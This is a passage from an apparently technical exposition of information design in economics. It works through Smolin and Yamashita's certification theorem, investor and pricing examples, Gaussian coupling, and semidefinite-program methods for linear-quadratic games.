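The principal wants to minimize the agent's expected payoff. But the agent can copy any obedient recommendation rule by choosing each profile in each state as often as the designer would recommend it. Under such a rule, player i's marginal payoff averages zero after every recommendation, so the λ_i terms average zero under any contract, and the agent earns the same payoff as the designer. The principal therefore cannot push the agent's payoff below the designer's best payoff.

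### The certification theorem

Suppose that π is an obedient rule and that there is a contract λ under which, in every state, π puts positive probability only on profiles that maximize w. Then π is an optimal rule, λ is an optimal contract, and the two problems have the same value. Smolin and Yamashita call λ a certificate of π.

To prove this, take any obedient rule π′. Then

∫ v dπ′ = ∫ w dπ′ ≤ ∫ γ dμ0.

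The equality holds because the λ_i terms average zero under an obedient rule. The inequality holds because γ(ω) is the maximum of w in state ω, and it holds with equality for π, which uses only profiles that attain this maximum. So no obedient rule earns more than π. Every contract's bound is at least what π earns, and λ's bound equals it, so no contract gives a smaller upper bound than λ.

Both conditions are easy to check. Obedience is one equation for each player and recommendation, and the agent's problem is an ordinary maximization in each state, without any beliefs or strategic reasoning. Finding λ is the hard part. One usually guesses the form of the multipliers, solves the agent's problem, and then looks for an information structure that leads the players to choose the same actions.

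### Ten investors and one project

Smolin and Yamashita apply the theorem to N investors who each decide how much to put into a project of unknown quality θ. Each unit invested returns θ − rT, where T is the total investment and r > 0 measures congestion, and costs c. With ω = (θ − c)/r, investor i's payoff is r(ω − T)a_i. The factor r only changes the units, so we can drop it. The marginal payoff is then

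∂u_i/∂a_i = ω − T − a_i.

The designer wants to maximize total profit, v = (ω − T)T. A designer who could choose the investments directly would set T = ω/2.

Information cannot make total investment efficient on average. Each investor's marginal payoff averages zero, so E[a_i] = E[ω] − E[T]. Summing over the N investors gives E[T] = N/(N + 1) × E[ω], whatever they know. With ten investors, expected total investment is 10/11 of E[ω] when it should be half, because each investor ignores the congestion they impose on the others. The designer can only change how investment varies with quality.

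With no information, investment does not vary with quality. Under full disclosure, total investment is T = Nω/(N + 1), so ten investors raise it by 0.91 for each extra unit of quality, whereas the ideal is 0.5. If only one investor learns the quality, the others invest a fixed amount, and the informed investor responds as a monopolist would, raising investment by exactly 0.5 per unit.

Suppose that N = 10 and that ω has mean 1 and variance 1. If only one investor knows ω, the other nine each invest 1/11. The informed investor chooses half of ω − 9/11, so

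T = ω/2 + 9/22.

To certify this rule, give every investor the same constant multiplier λ. The agent's payoff becomes

w = (ω − T)T + λ Σ_i (ω − T − a_i) = 10λω + (ω − 11λ)T − T².

The individual investments enter only through their total, and w is highest at T = (ω − 11λ)/2. This equals the total under the rule if λ = −9/121, or about −0.074. The state price is then

γ(ω) = ¼(ω + 9/11)² − (90/121)ω,

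whose average is 0.333. By the theorem, no information structure earns more.

The multiplier is negative because investors already invest too much on average. If every investor's marginal payoff rose by a small ε, total investment would rise by 10ε/11. At the average quality and investment, an extra unit of investment changes total profit by 1 − 2 × 10/11 = −9/11. The designer would therefore lose 90ε/121, or 9ε/121 for each of the ten investors, which matches the multiplier of −9/121 on each investor's constraint.

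The table compares the designer's payoffs for different numbers of investors. In the third row, ω is normal and each investor gets a separate signal equal to ω plus independent normal noise, with the best amount of noise. The other rows hold for any distribution of ω with mean 1 and variance 1.

| Who learns the quality | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
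| Everybody | 0.444 | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Everybody, with independent noise | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.136 |
| One investor | 0.472 | 0.333 | 0.260 |
| (Designer chooses the investments) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With many investors, competition eliminates the profit under both full disclosure and no disclosure. If only one investor is informed, total profit never falls below a quarter of the variance of ω. Informing a second investor when N = 10 would lower total profit from 0.333 to 0.305. Public announcements do no better than full disclosure, because total profit under a public signal is N/(N + 1)² times the average square of the investors' shared estimate of ω, which is largest when they know ω exactly.

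The informed investor gets the whole gain, with an expected profit of 0.258. Each of the other nine expects 0.008, the same as with no information. They would prefer full disclosure, under which every investor would expect 0.017. The designer could avoid favouring anyone by choosing the informed investor by lot, which would give each investor an expected profit of 0.033.

Smolin and Yamashita see a parallel with venture capital, where firms cultivate close relationships with a few investors who learn more than the rest, though they note that this practice has other explanations. Their model also describes firms that choose how much to produce when demand is uncertain. A trade association that cannot legally fix output could still raise the industry's profits by telling only one firm what demand will be.

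The model allows negative investments, and the informed investor chooses one whenever ω is below 9/11, which happens 43% of the time if ω is normal. If investments cannot be negative, an investor who chooses 0 may have a negative marginal payoff, so the first-order condition at 0 becomes an inequality and the multiplier there cannot be positive. The value −0.074 meets this requirement, so 0.333 is still an upper bound, but informing one investor no longer attains it.

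### One certificate covers every optimal rule

Suppose λ certifies π and π′ is another optimal rule. Under the contract λ, the agent earns as much by copying π′ as by copying π. Since w never exceeds γ, the agent can earn this much only if π′ also uses only profiles that maximize w, except in states of total probability zero. So λ certifies π′ as well.

A single certificate therefore restricts all optimal rules. In the investor game, every optimal rule makes total investment equal to ω/2 + 9/22 in almost every state, but many rules satisfy this condition. If the agent has only one best profile in each state, the optimal rule is unique.

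### When the prior changes

The agent already knows the state, so the prior does not enter the agent's problem and affects only which rules are obedient. Smolin and Yamashita conclude that a certificate remains valid under a new prior for any obedient rule that, in each state, recommends only profiles that the original rule recommended there with positive probability. The new rule may recommend these profiles with different probabilities, because the agent is indifferent among all the profiles that the original rule used in that state.

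The third worked case of the previous section, with v = 3a² − 2a³ and a uniform state, illustrates the result. The designer reveals states below ¼ and pools the rest, whose mean is 5/8. If the states below ¼ become twice as likely and the probabilities of the others fall in proportion, the pooled mean is still 5/8, so the same rule is optimal. But if the relative probabilities of the pooled states also change in a way that moves their mean, the receiver takes an action that the old rule never recommended, and the old certificate no longer proves that the rule is optimal.

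In the investor game, the same certificate works for every distribution of quality with mean 1. If the mean changes, the uninformed investors choose different amounts and the multiplier changes in proportion to the mean, but informing one investor is still optimal. The designer can therefore choose the rule without knowing the distribution. Similarly, whenever full disclosure has a certificate under one prior, it is optimal under every prior, because each player's action in a given state does not depend on how likely that state was.

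With finitely many actions, the general result fails. In the running investment example with one firm, the government's best rule always recommends investing in the good state and does so with probability 0.55 in the bad one. Lowering 0.55 to 0.3 gives another obedient rule that can recommend the same actions in each state as before, but the firm invests only 65% of the time instead of 77.5%. The certificate requires the firm to be indifferent when told to invest, but under the new rule it strictly prefers to invest, which is possible because obedience is an inequality in this game. In a concave game, obedience is an equation, so every obedient rule satisfies it with equality, and only the agent's choices remain to be checked. Full disclosure is an exception, since Galperti and colleagues found that with one receiver it stays optimal under other priors even when actions are finite.

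### Why independent noise is not optimal

Many economic models assume that each player sees the state plus independent normal noise. Such signals can lead to any combination of actions in any state. If the resulting rule had a certificate, the agent would be indifferent among all profiles in every state. Every obedient rule would then earn the designer the same payoff, so information would not matter to the designer.

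In the investor game information does matter, since total profit is 0.165 under full disclosure and 0.083 under no disclosure. Independent noise is therefore not optimal. It helps somewhat, because investors who trust their signals less react less strongly to them. With ten investors, the best independent noise has 3.5 times the variance of the quality and raises total profit to 0.222. But the noise also makes total investment vary at random, which never happens under an optimal rule.

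Smolin and Yamashita point out that independent noise may be optimal in the limit as the number of players grows, because it can average out. This does not happen in the investor game, where each investor needs more noise as the number of investors grows. In the limit, total profit is an eighth of the variance of ω instead of a quarter.

Miyashita and Ui's *LQG Information Design* (2023) reaches a related conclusion for a class of games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed states and signals. Either revealing nothing is optimal, or every optimal information structure would let someone who saw all the players' signals work out the state.

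### When a certificate exists

The certification theorem does not guarantee that a certificate exists. There may be a duality gap, where even the best contract gives a bound above the designer's best payoff. Or the contracts' bounds may come arbitrarily close to the best payoff without any contract reaching it. In either case no optimal rule has a certificate, because a contract that certified one would certify them all.

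In an earlier version of the paper, Smolin and Yamashita (2025) state a general theorem that rules out a gap under three conditions:

- The payoffs of the designer and the players are continuous.
- The designer's payoff from full disclosure is finite.
- A growing sequence of compact sets of states has probability approaching one, and when the state is confined to any of these sets, the designer loses nothing by also confining actions to some compact set.

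The proof first establishes the result for compact sets of states and then takes a limit. For each compact set, it finds multipliers that are nearly optimal there and applies them to all states. States outside the set become rare in the limit, and the argument is that they therefore add little to the bound. But the multipliers change with the set, and the three conditions do not limit how large the bound becomes in those rare states.

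The 2026 version drops this theorem. It keeps the result for compact sets of states and actions, where there is no gap if the designer's payoff and the players' marginal payoffs are continuous. For unbounded sets, Smolin and Yamashita now write that a general theorem would need further assumptions to stop probability from "escaping to infinity". The investor game, where investments are unbounded, does not need such a theorem, because its certificate proves that there is no gap.

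Even with compact sets and no gap, a certificate may not exist. Suppose that there is one receiver with payoff −(a − ω)²/2, that actions lie between −2 and 2, that ω is uniform on [0, 1], and that the designer gets −√|a|. The receiver chooses the expected value of ω, and −√a is convex for positive a, so full disclosure is optimal and earns −2/3. A certificate would need the prices γ(ω) = −√ω. At a = 0, the dual constraint would then require

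−√ω ≥ λ(0)ω,

or λ(0) ≤ −1/√ω, for almost every ω. No number is low enough, because −1/√ω falls without limit as ω approaches 0. The failure has little practical importance, since setting λ(0) = −10 gives a bound only 1/6000 above the best payoff, and lower values bring it closer still.

### Multipliers that vary with the action

In the investor game, the multiplier could be constant because payoffs were quadratic. An appendix to the 2025 version of Smolin and Yamashita's paper gives an example without quadratic payoffs. A retailer and a consumer each choose how intensively to search on a new app, from 0 to 1. The app is good (ω = 1) or bad (ω = 0). Player i's payoff is ωa_1a_2 minus a cost. The marginal cost is 27/64 up to an intensity of ¾ and a_i³ above that. The designer wants to maximize the sum a_1 + a_2.

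If both players believe that the app is good with probability p, then in the designer's best equilibrium they both choose √p when p is at least 9/16, and 0 otherwise. When the prior is 0.3, the best public signal raises this belief to 9/16 with probability 0.533 and otherwise reveals that the app is bad. Both players choose ¾ in the first case and 0 in the second, so the designer's expected payoff is 0.8.

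To check whether private signals could do better, set λ_i(a_i) = 64a_i/27 for intensities below ¾ and 1/a_i² from ¾ upwards. Each multiplier times the marginal cost is then exactly a_i, which cancels the designer's payoff and leaves

w = ω[λ_1(a_1)a_2 + λ_2(a_2)a_1].

In the bad state this is zero for every profile, so the agent is willing to choose whatever the rule recommends. In the good state it is largest when both players are at ¾, where it equals 8/3. It is 2.53 with one player at 1 and 2 with both at 1. The bound is therefore 0.3 × 8/3 = 0.8, so private signals cannot improve on the public one.

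When the players choose 0, their marginal payoffs are negative instead of zero. The theorem still applies because the multiplier at 0 is zero, so its product with the marginal payoff is also zero.

The same certificate works for every prior up to 9/16. Above that, the designer's best public policy is to reveal nothing, and the certificate's bound is higher than the payoff from that policy. At a prior of 0.64, for example, revealing nothing gives the designer 1.6 and the bound is 1.71, so these multipliers do not determine whether private signals would help.

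### Smooth payoffs that are not concave

If payoffs are differentiable but not concave, the dual still gives an upper bound when actions are interior, as with one receiver. However, some rules that satisfy the first-order conditions are not obedient. Smolin and Yamashita suggest solving the program and then checking whether the players would follow the recommendations. If they would, the rule is optimal.

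The check can fail badly. Suppose a single player's payoff from action a is −(a² − 1)²/4, which has zero slope at −1, 0 and 1, and the designer's payoff is −a². The program recommends 0, which would give the designer 0. But 0 is the player's worst action between −1 and 1, so the player would choose −1 or 1 instead, and the designer would get −1.

The larger set of rules does describe players who adjust their actions gradually instead of optimizing. In the example above, such a player who starts at exactly 0 never moves. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2025) studies games without an uncertain state in which all players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff, using the same shrinking step sizes. Let h be any smooth function of player i's action. Over T rounds, the average of h′(a_i) ∂u_i/∂a_i approaches zero at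 a rate of about 1/√T if the action sets are regular enough and play stays away from their boundaries. This is the first-order condition in the program, with h′ in place of the multiplier λ_i. A dual solution with smooth multipliers therefore also bounds the designer's long-run average payoff when players learn this way.

Part of Ahunbay's motivation is that non-concave games may have no Nash equilibrium. Points where the slope of every player's payoff is zero exist, but even approximating one is computationally hard in general.

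It can also be hard to tell whether a game is concave. In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) consider games with polynomial payoffs in which a player may choose several numbers at once. They prove that checking concavity is NP-hard if even one player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own action.

Leon and colleagues also give a partial remedy. A game is concave if a certain polynomial, built from the second derivatives of the payoffs, is never negative. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, with extra terms that account for the limits on actions. A computer can search for such a formula by solving a semidefinite program, a generalization of a linear program. If the search fails, it can continue with formulas of higher degree. They show that this eventually succeeds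 for almost all concave games, but nobody knows in advance how high the degree must be, and the programs grow quickly. In practice, the method handles roughly a dozen variables when the polynomials have degree four or six.

Quadratic payoffs avoid the difficulty. In the game above, the second derivative of an investor's payoff with respect to their own action is −2 regardless of the actions chosen, so the game is concave for any number of investors.

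## Linear-quadratic games: targeted disclosure and Gaussian signals

The certification theorem can confirm that a rule is optimal but gives no method for finding the multipliers. In linear-quadratic games we can derive them. Each player's marginal payoff is linear in the state and the actions, and the designer's payoff is quadratic. If the multipliers are affine (a constant plus a multiple of the action), the agent who controls everyone maximizes a quadratic function, and the best profile is linear in the state. Smolin and Yamashita use such multipliers to solve two classes of games with identical players.

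### The certificate for a common state

Suppose that all N players care about the same number ω, measured so that its mean is zero. Let ā be the average action and z the average of the squared actions. Player i's marginal payoff is

∂u_i/∂a_i = ω + q_o a_i + q_c ā,

where q_o and q_o + q_c are negative. The designer's payoff is

v = hωā + p_o z + p_c ā², with h ≥ 0.

(Information cannot change the expected action, so a term proportional to ā alone would not affect the choice of rule. The constant part of the multiplier only offsets such a term, and we can drop both.)

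Give every player the multiplier λ_i(a_i) = x a_i/N. The agent's payoff becomes

w = (h + x)ωā + (p_c + x q_c)ā² + (p_o + x q_o)z.

The last coefficient determines what this multiplier can certify. If it is positive, the agent can earn an unlimited amount by spreading the players' actions apart while keeping their average fixed. If it is negative, the agent wants everyone to take the same action, and the multiplier can certify only full disclosure or no disclosure. To certify anything in between, the coefficient must be zero, so x = −p_o/q_o. The agent then cares only about the average action and chooses

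ā = cω, where c = (p_o − h q_o) / [2(p_c q_o − p_o q_c)].

This is a maximum only if p_c q_o > p_o q_c. Any obedient rule that produces this average action in every state is optimal.

### How many players to inform

Under targeted disclosure, the designer tells k players the state and tells the others nothing. The uninformed players choose 0, and the informed ones choose −ω/(q_o + q_c k/N). Setting the resulting average equal to cω gives the number of players to inform:

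k* = N q_o(h q_o − p_o) / [q_o(2p_c − h q_c) − p_o q_c].

For example, suppose that each of ten firms invests a_i at a cost of a_i²/2. The return per unit is ω minus d times the total investment of the other firms, and the designer maximizes the firms' total payoff. The formula then simplifies to k* = 1/d − 1. At d = ½ this is the investor game of the previous section in different units, and k* = 1. At d = 0.2 the designer should inform four firms:

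| Firms informed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff (variance of ω = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.772 | 0.638 |

Each additional informed firm uses the information but also reduces the other firms' returns just when the state is high. If d is at most 1/11, this harm is small enough that full disclosure is optimal.

As in the investor game, the best choice does not depend on how the state is distributed.

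### Maximizing disagreement

Smolin and Yamashita also ask how far apart the opinions of rational people can be if they differ only in their information. Each player predicts ω and has payoff −(a_i − ω)²/2, so each player's best prediction is their expected value of ω. The designer maximizes the sum of (a_i − a_j)² over all ordered pairs of players, which equals 2N²(z − ā²).

A public announcement produces zero disagreement because everyone makes the same prediction. If the designer informs k players, each of them disagrees with each of the N − k others, and the expected sum is 2k(N − k) times the variance of ω. This is largest at k = N/2, which agrees with the formula for k*. The certificate proves that no private signals can do better. Smolin and Yamashita note that Arieli and Babichenko reached the same policy when disagreement is measured between the players' whole beliefs instead of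 their predictions.

Smolin and Yamashita relate this to the segregation of news audiences, in which different groups learn about different topics. The result shows that polarization can arise without misinformation or faulty reasoning. It does not measure how much observed polarization comes from this source, and the designer in the model aims to divide people, whereas a news market may not.

### When k* is not a whole number or is out of range

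If k* is not a whole number, the payoff from ā = cω is still an upper bound, and targeted disclosure comes close to it. In the investment example with d = 0.23, k* is about 3.35. Informing three firms gives a payoff of 0.704, informing four gives 0.700, and the bound is 0.706. In the prediction game with an odd number of players, the best targeted rule falls short of the bound by a fraction 1/N², which is 11% for three players and less than 1% for eleven.

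A different rule may reach the bound. Suppose three players predict a state ω that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Half the time, the designer recommends ω/2 to everyone. Otherwise, the designer recommends ω to two players chosen at random and −ω/2 to the third. A player who hears ½ thinks ω = 1 is three times as likely as ω = −1, so the best prediction is ½. The recommendations always add to 3ω/2, as the certificate requires. The expected disagreement is 4.5, compared with 4 when the designer informs one or two players.

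This rule uses a lottery because the state takes only two values. Candogan and Strack (2023), in *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents*, prove that some optimal rule recommends a single action profile in each state, without a lottery, if the state is bounded and continuously distributed, actions are bounded and payoffs are linear in the state.

When k* is below 0 or above N, either full disclosure or no disclosure is optimal, but we cannot find out which by rounding k* to the nearer end of the range. The prediction game shows why. If the designer's payoff is p_o z + p_c ā², informing k players earns

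p_o(k/N) + p_c(k/N)²

times the variance of the state. This is a parabola in the share of informed players, and k* marks its turning point, which may be a peak or a trough:

| p_o | p_c | k* | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | N/2 | Inform half the players |
| −1 | 1 | N/2 | Full or no disclosure |
| 1 | 1 | −N/2 | Full disclosure |
| −1 | −1 | −N/2 | No disclosure |

The designer in the second row wants to minimize disagreement, so informing half the players is the worst targeted rule. The condition p_c q_o > p_o q_c excludes this case. Smolin and Yamashita omit the condition from their 2025 theorem and state that k* is optimal whenever it is a whole number from 0 to N.

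No disclosure is optimal if p_o ≤ h q_o and p_o + p_c ≤ h(q_o + q_c). We can check this by setting x = −h, which removes the state from the agent's choice and makes zero the best action for everyone. Full disclosure is optimal if p_o + p_c ≥ h(q_o + q_c) and (h q_o + p_o)(q_o + q_c) ≥ 2q_o(p_o + p_c).

### Gaussian coupling

If the state is normally distributed, the designer can also reach the optimal average by giving every player a partly informative signal. Smolin and Yamashita call this Gaussian coupling. The designer draws an independent normal noise term e_i for each player and sends

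s_i = cω + e_i − (the average of the other players' noise terms).

Each noise term enters one signal with weight 1 and the other N − 1 signals with weight −1/(N − 1), so the noise cancels in the average signal, which is exactly cω. With the right noise variance, each player's best action equals their signal.

With two players in the prediction game, the signals are ω/2 + η and ω/2 − η, where the variance of η is a quarter of the variance of ω. Each signal halves a player's variance about the state, and the two together reveal the state. In general, each signal removes a share k*/N of the variance. Targeted disclosure gives k* players all the information, whereas coupling gives every player a fraction k*/N of it. Coupling therefore reaches the bound for any k* between 0 and N, including values that are not whole numbers.

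Coupling depends on the normal prior. If ω were 1 or −1 with equal probability and the designer sent two players the same kind of signals, a player with the signal 0.5 would predict 0.76, and the two predictions would no longer add up to ω. The expected disagreement would be about 82% of what the designer gets by informing one player. Targeted disclosure does not have this problem, because an informed player knows the state and an uninformed player knows only its mean.

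### Several states: linear disclosure

In Smolin and Yamashita's second class of games, each player instead cares about a separate component ω_i of the state, such as demand for their own product. The components are jointly normal, and none is an exact function of the others. Payoffs are again quadratic and symmetric.

After normalization, the designer's problem reduces to choosing one number x in the multiplier λ_i(a_i) = x a_i:

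1. For any x above a certain threshold, the agent's payoff is strictly concave in the whole profile, so the agent has a single best profile in each state. Every action in it is a linear function of the components.
2. Let W(x) be the agent's expected payoff. It grows without limit as x falls to the threshold and as x rises to infinity, so it has a minimum at some x* in between.
3. At the minimum, a small change in x has no effect on W. The effect of such a change is the sum over players of the expected product of a_i and player i's marginal payoff, so this sum is zero. By symmetry, each player's term is zero too.
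4. The actions and marginal payoffs are linear in normal variables, so they are jointly normal, with mean zero. If their product averages zero, they are independent. The marginal payoff therefore averages zero after every recommendation, and the rule is obedient.

The designer can thus tell each player only one weighted sum of the components. Smolin and Yamashita call this linear disclosure. It needs no noise, because a player who hears only the sum cannot tell which component made it rise.

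The optimal rule is also unique, because the agent here has only one best profile in each state and every optimal rule has to recommend it. With a common state, the multiplier had to leave the agent indifferent among many profiles with the same average, which allowed several optimal rules.

### Price recommendations for two competing firms

Smolin and Yamashita apply linear disclosure to a platform that knows demand better than the two firms selling on it. Firm i sets a price a_i and sells ω_i − a_i + ηa_j units, where η measures how closely the products compete. The demand shocks ω_1 and ω_2 are independent and normal with the same variance. Each firm's cost is c times the square of its output. The platform maximizes δ times consumer surplus plus (1 − δ) times the firms' profits.

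The best recommended price is a constant plus r_o times the firm's own shock plus r_c times its rival's. For c = 1 and η = ½, the coefficients are as follows:

| Weight δ on consumers | r_o | r_c | Correlation of the two prices | Standard deviation of a price (1 for a shock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Just below 11/18 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
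| Just above 11/18 | 0.29 | −0.27 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | −0.25 | −0.87 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

At a weight of 11/18 (about 0.61), the optimal prices switch abruptly from moving together to moving in almost exactly opposite directions. Below this weight, they are close to the prices under full disclosure, where r_o = 0.87 and r_c = 0.33. A platform that cares only about consumers reveals no information.

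The jump is in how strongly the sum of the two prices responds to total demand. The coefficient is 1.18 just below the jump and 0.02 just above it, while the gap between the prices responds to the gap between the shocks with a coefficient of 0.56 on both sides. Firms gain when prices follow total demand, but consumers lose because prices are then high when they want to buy most. At a weight of 11/18, the multipliers leave the agent indifferent to how strongly the sum responds, and obedience allows only the coefficients 1.18 and 0.02. The platform is indifferent between them, and a slight change in the weight makes one strictly better.

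Smolin and Yamashita suggest that price correlations could show which side of the market an algorithm favours, and warn that a small change in its objective could destabilize prices. The model has only one period, so the warning is based on a comparison of two optimal policies. The model also allows negative prices, as is common with linear demand and normal shocks.

### Choosing covariances instead of probabilities

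When payoffs are quadratic, the designer's expected payoff depends only on averages, variances and covariances. The designer can therefore choose a covariance matrix instead of a probability for every combination of actions and states. The main restriction is that this matrix M must be positive semidefinite, meaning that yᵀMy ≥ 0 for every vector y. Every covariance matrix has this property because yᵀMy is the variance of a weighted sum. Maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints and this condition is a semidefinite program.

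Tamura (2012), in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, uses this approach for public announcements, which include the case of one receiver. The sender's payoff is the average of a quadratic function mᵀVm, where m lists the expected values of the state's components after the announcement. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the state and S that of m. The part of Σ that remains after an announcement, averaged over announcements, is Σ − S, which must also be positive semidefinite. The sender's payoff therefore cannot exceed the value of this program, in which the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

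maximize tr(VS)
subject to S and Σ − S positive semidefinite.

The dual variable is a matrix Γ:

minimize tr(ΣΓ)
subject to Γ and Γ − V positive semidefinite.

These constraints make xᵀΓx a convex function that is never below xᵀVx. The dual is thus Dworczak and Martini's problem of finding the price function with the lowest expected value under the prior, restricted to quadratic functions.

Tamura solves the program by rescaling the state so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The payoff matrix becomes W = Σ^½VΣ^½, and the optimal value is the sum of W's positive eigenvalues. The corresponding eigenvectors give the only weighted sums of the rescaled components that the sender should reveal. If the state is normal, announcing these sums attains the bound.

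With other priors, the bound still holds, but linear announcements may not reach it. For example, if the payoff is m_1² + 2m_1m_2 and the two components are independent and uniform on an interval of length 1, the bound is 0.1348 and the best linear announcement yields 0.1327. However, revealing the sum does attain the bound for the product of two uniform qualities in the section on one receiver.

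### The semidefinite program for games

Miyashita and Ui's *LQG Information Design* extends this approach to several players with private signals. Player i's marginal payoff is

Σ_k r_ik θ_k − Σ_j q_ij a_j,

where the θ_k are the components of the state. The designer chooses the covariances X_ij between actions i and j, and the covariances Y_ik between action i and component k. Let Z be the fixed covariance matrix of the state. The program maximizes a linear function of X and Y subject to

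Σ_j q_ij X_ij = Σ_k r_ik Y_ik for every player i,

and to the condition that X, Y and Z together form a positive semidefinite matrix. The equation says that a player's action is uncorrelated with that player's marginal payoff. Every obedient rule satisfies it, whatever the distribution of the state. If the state is normal, any X and Y that satisfy the constraints arise from some jointly normal signals. The designer then loses nothing by using only such signals.

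The obedience conditions now amount to one equation per player, instead of one per recommendation. The dual therefore has one number λ_i for each player and a symmetric matrix Γ in place of the state prices:

minimize tr(ZΓ)
subject to θᵀΓθ ≥ v(a, θ) + Σ_i λ_i a_i ∂u_i/∂a_i for every a and θ,

with all means normalized to zero. This is the dual of a concave game with state prices restricted to the quadratic function θᵀΓθ and multipliers restricted to λ_i a_i. Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic function of a and θ that can never be negative, so the infinitely many constraints become the single condition that its matrix is positive semidefinite.

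Suppose the designer in the two-player prediction game maximizes (a_1 − a_2)². With λ_1 = λ_2 = 2 and Γ = 1, the difference between the two sides of the dual constraint is (a_1 + a_2 − ω)². This is never negative, so the designer's payoff is at most the variance of ω. A rule reaches this bound, and is therefore optimal, exactly when a_1 + a_2 = ω. Informing only one player satisfies this condition, and so does Gaussian coupling.

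In general, a normal information structure is optimal exactly when the actions and the state satisfy a system of linear equations of this kind. If the equations determine the actions from the state, the optimal rule is noise-free and unique. If they determine the state from the actions, the players' signals together reveal the state, though it is possible that no single player knows it. In the two-player example, the equation determines ω from the actions but does not determine the actions from ω.

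*LQG Information Design* shows that a designer who maximizes the players' total payoff has a unique, noise-free optimal rule if each player has a separate component of the state and no component is an exact function of the others. The signals together then reveal the state. Under these conditions, full disclosure is optimal only if the players do not affect one another's marginal payoffs.

### What each approach assumes and proves

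Smolin and Yamashita's theorem covers any concave game, but their explicit solutions require identical players. Miyashita and Ui assume quadratic payoffs and a normal state. Under these assumptions, they prove that the primal and dual programs always have solutions with the same value, so every optimal rule has a certificate of optimality. Standard software can compute this certificate even when the players differ.

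The semidefinite program can therefore handle networks in which each player affects only some of the others. Suppose ten firms in a ring each compete only with their two neighbours, all care about the same state, and the designer maximizes their total payoff. Each unit a neighbour invests lowers a firm's return by 0.3, so the combined effect of both neighbours is 0.6 per unit. The optimal signals remove only a third of each firm's uncertainty. If each firm instead competes with all nine others, with the same combined effect of 0.6, full disclosure is optimal.

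Miyashita and Ui connect the difference to the chromatic number of the network, the smallest number of colours needed to give connected players different colours. A ring of ten firms needs only two, so the designer can make neighbours' investments differ by sending different information to firms of different colours. When every firm competes with every other, ten firms need ten colours, and the designer has much less to gain from withholding information.

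Smolin and Yamashita's results for a common state hold for any prior if k* is a whole number from 0 to N. If the state is not normal, the value of the semidefinite program is still an upper bound, as in Tamura's problem, but Miyashita and Ui leave open whether the designer can always reach it with finitely many players. The three-player prediction rule above reaches it with a state that takes only two values. For a continuum of identical players, Miyashita and Ui proved in related work that informing a suitable fraction of them is optimal whatever the distribution of the state. The designer can inform any fraction of a continuum, so k* never needs rounding.
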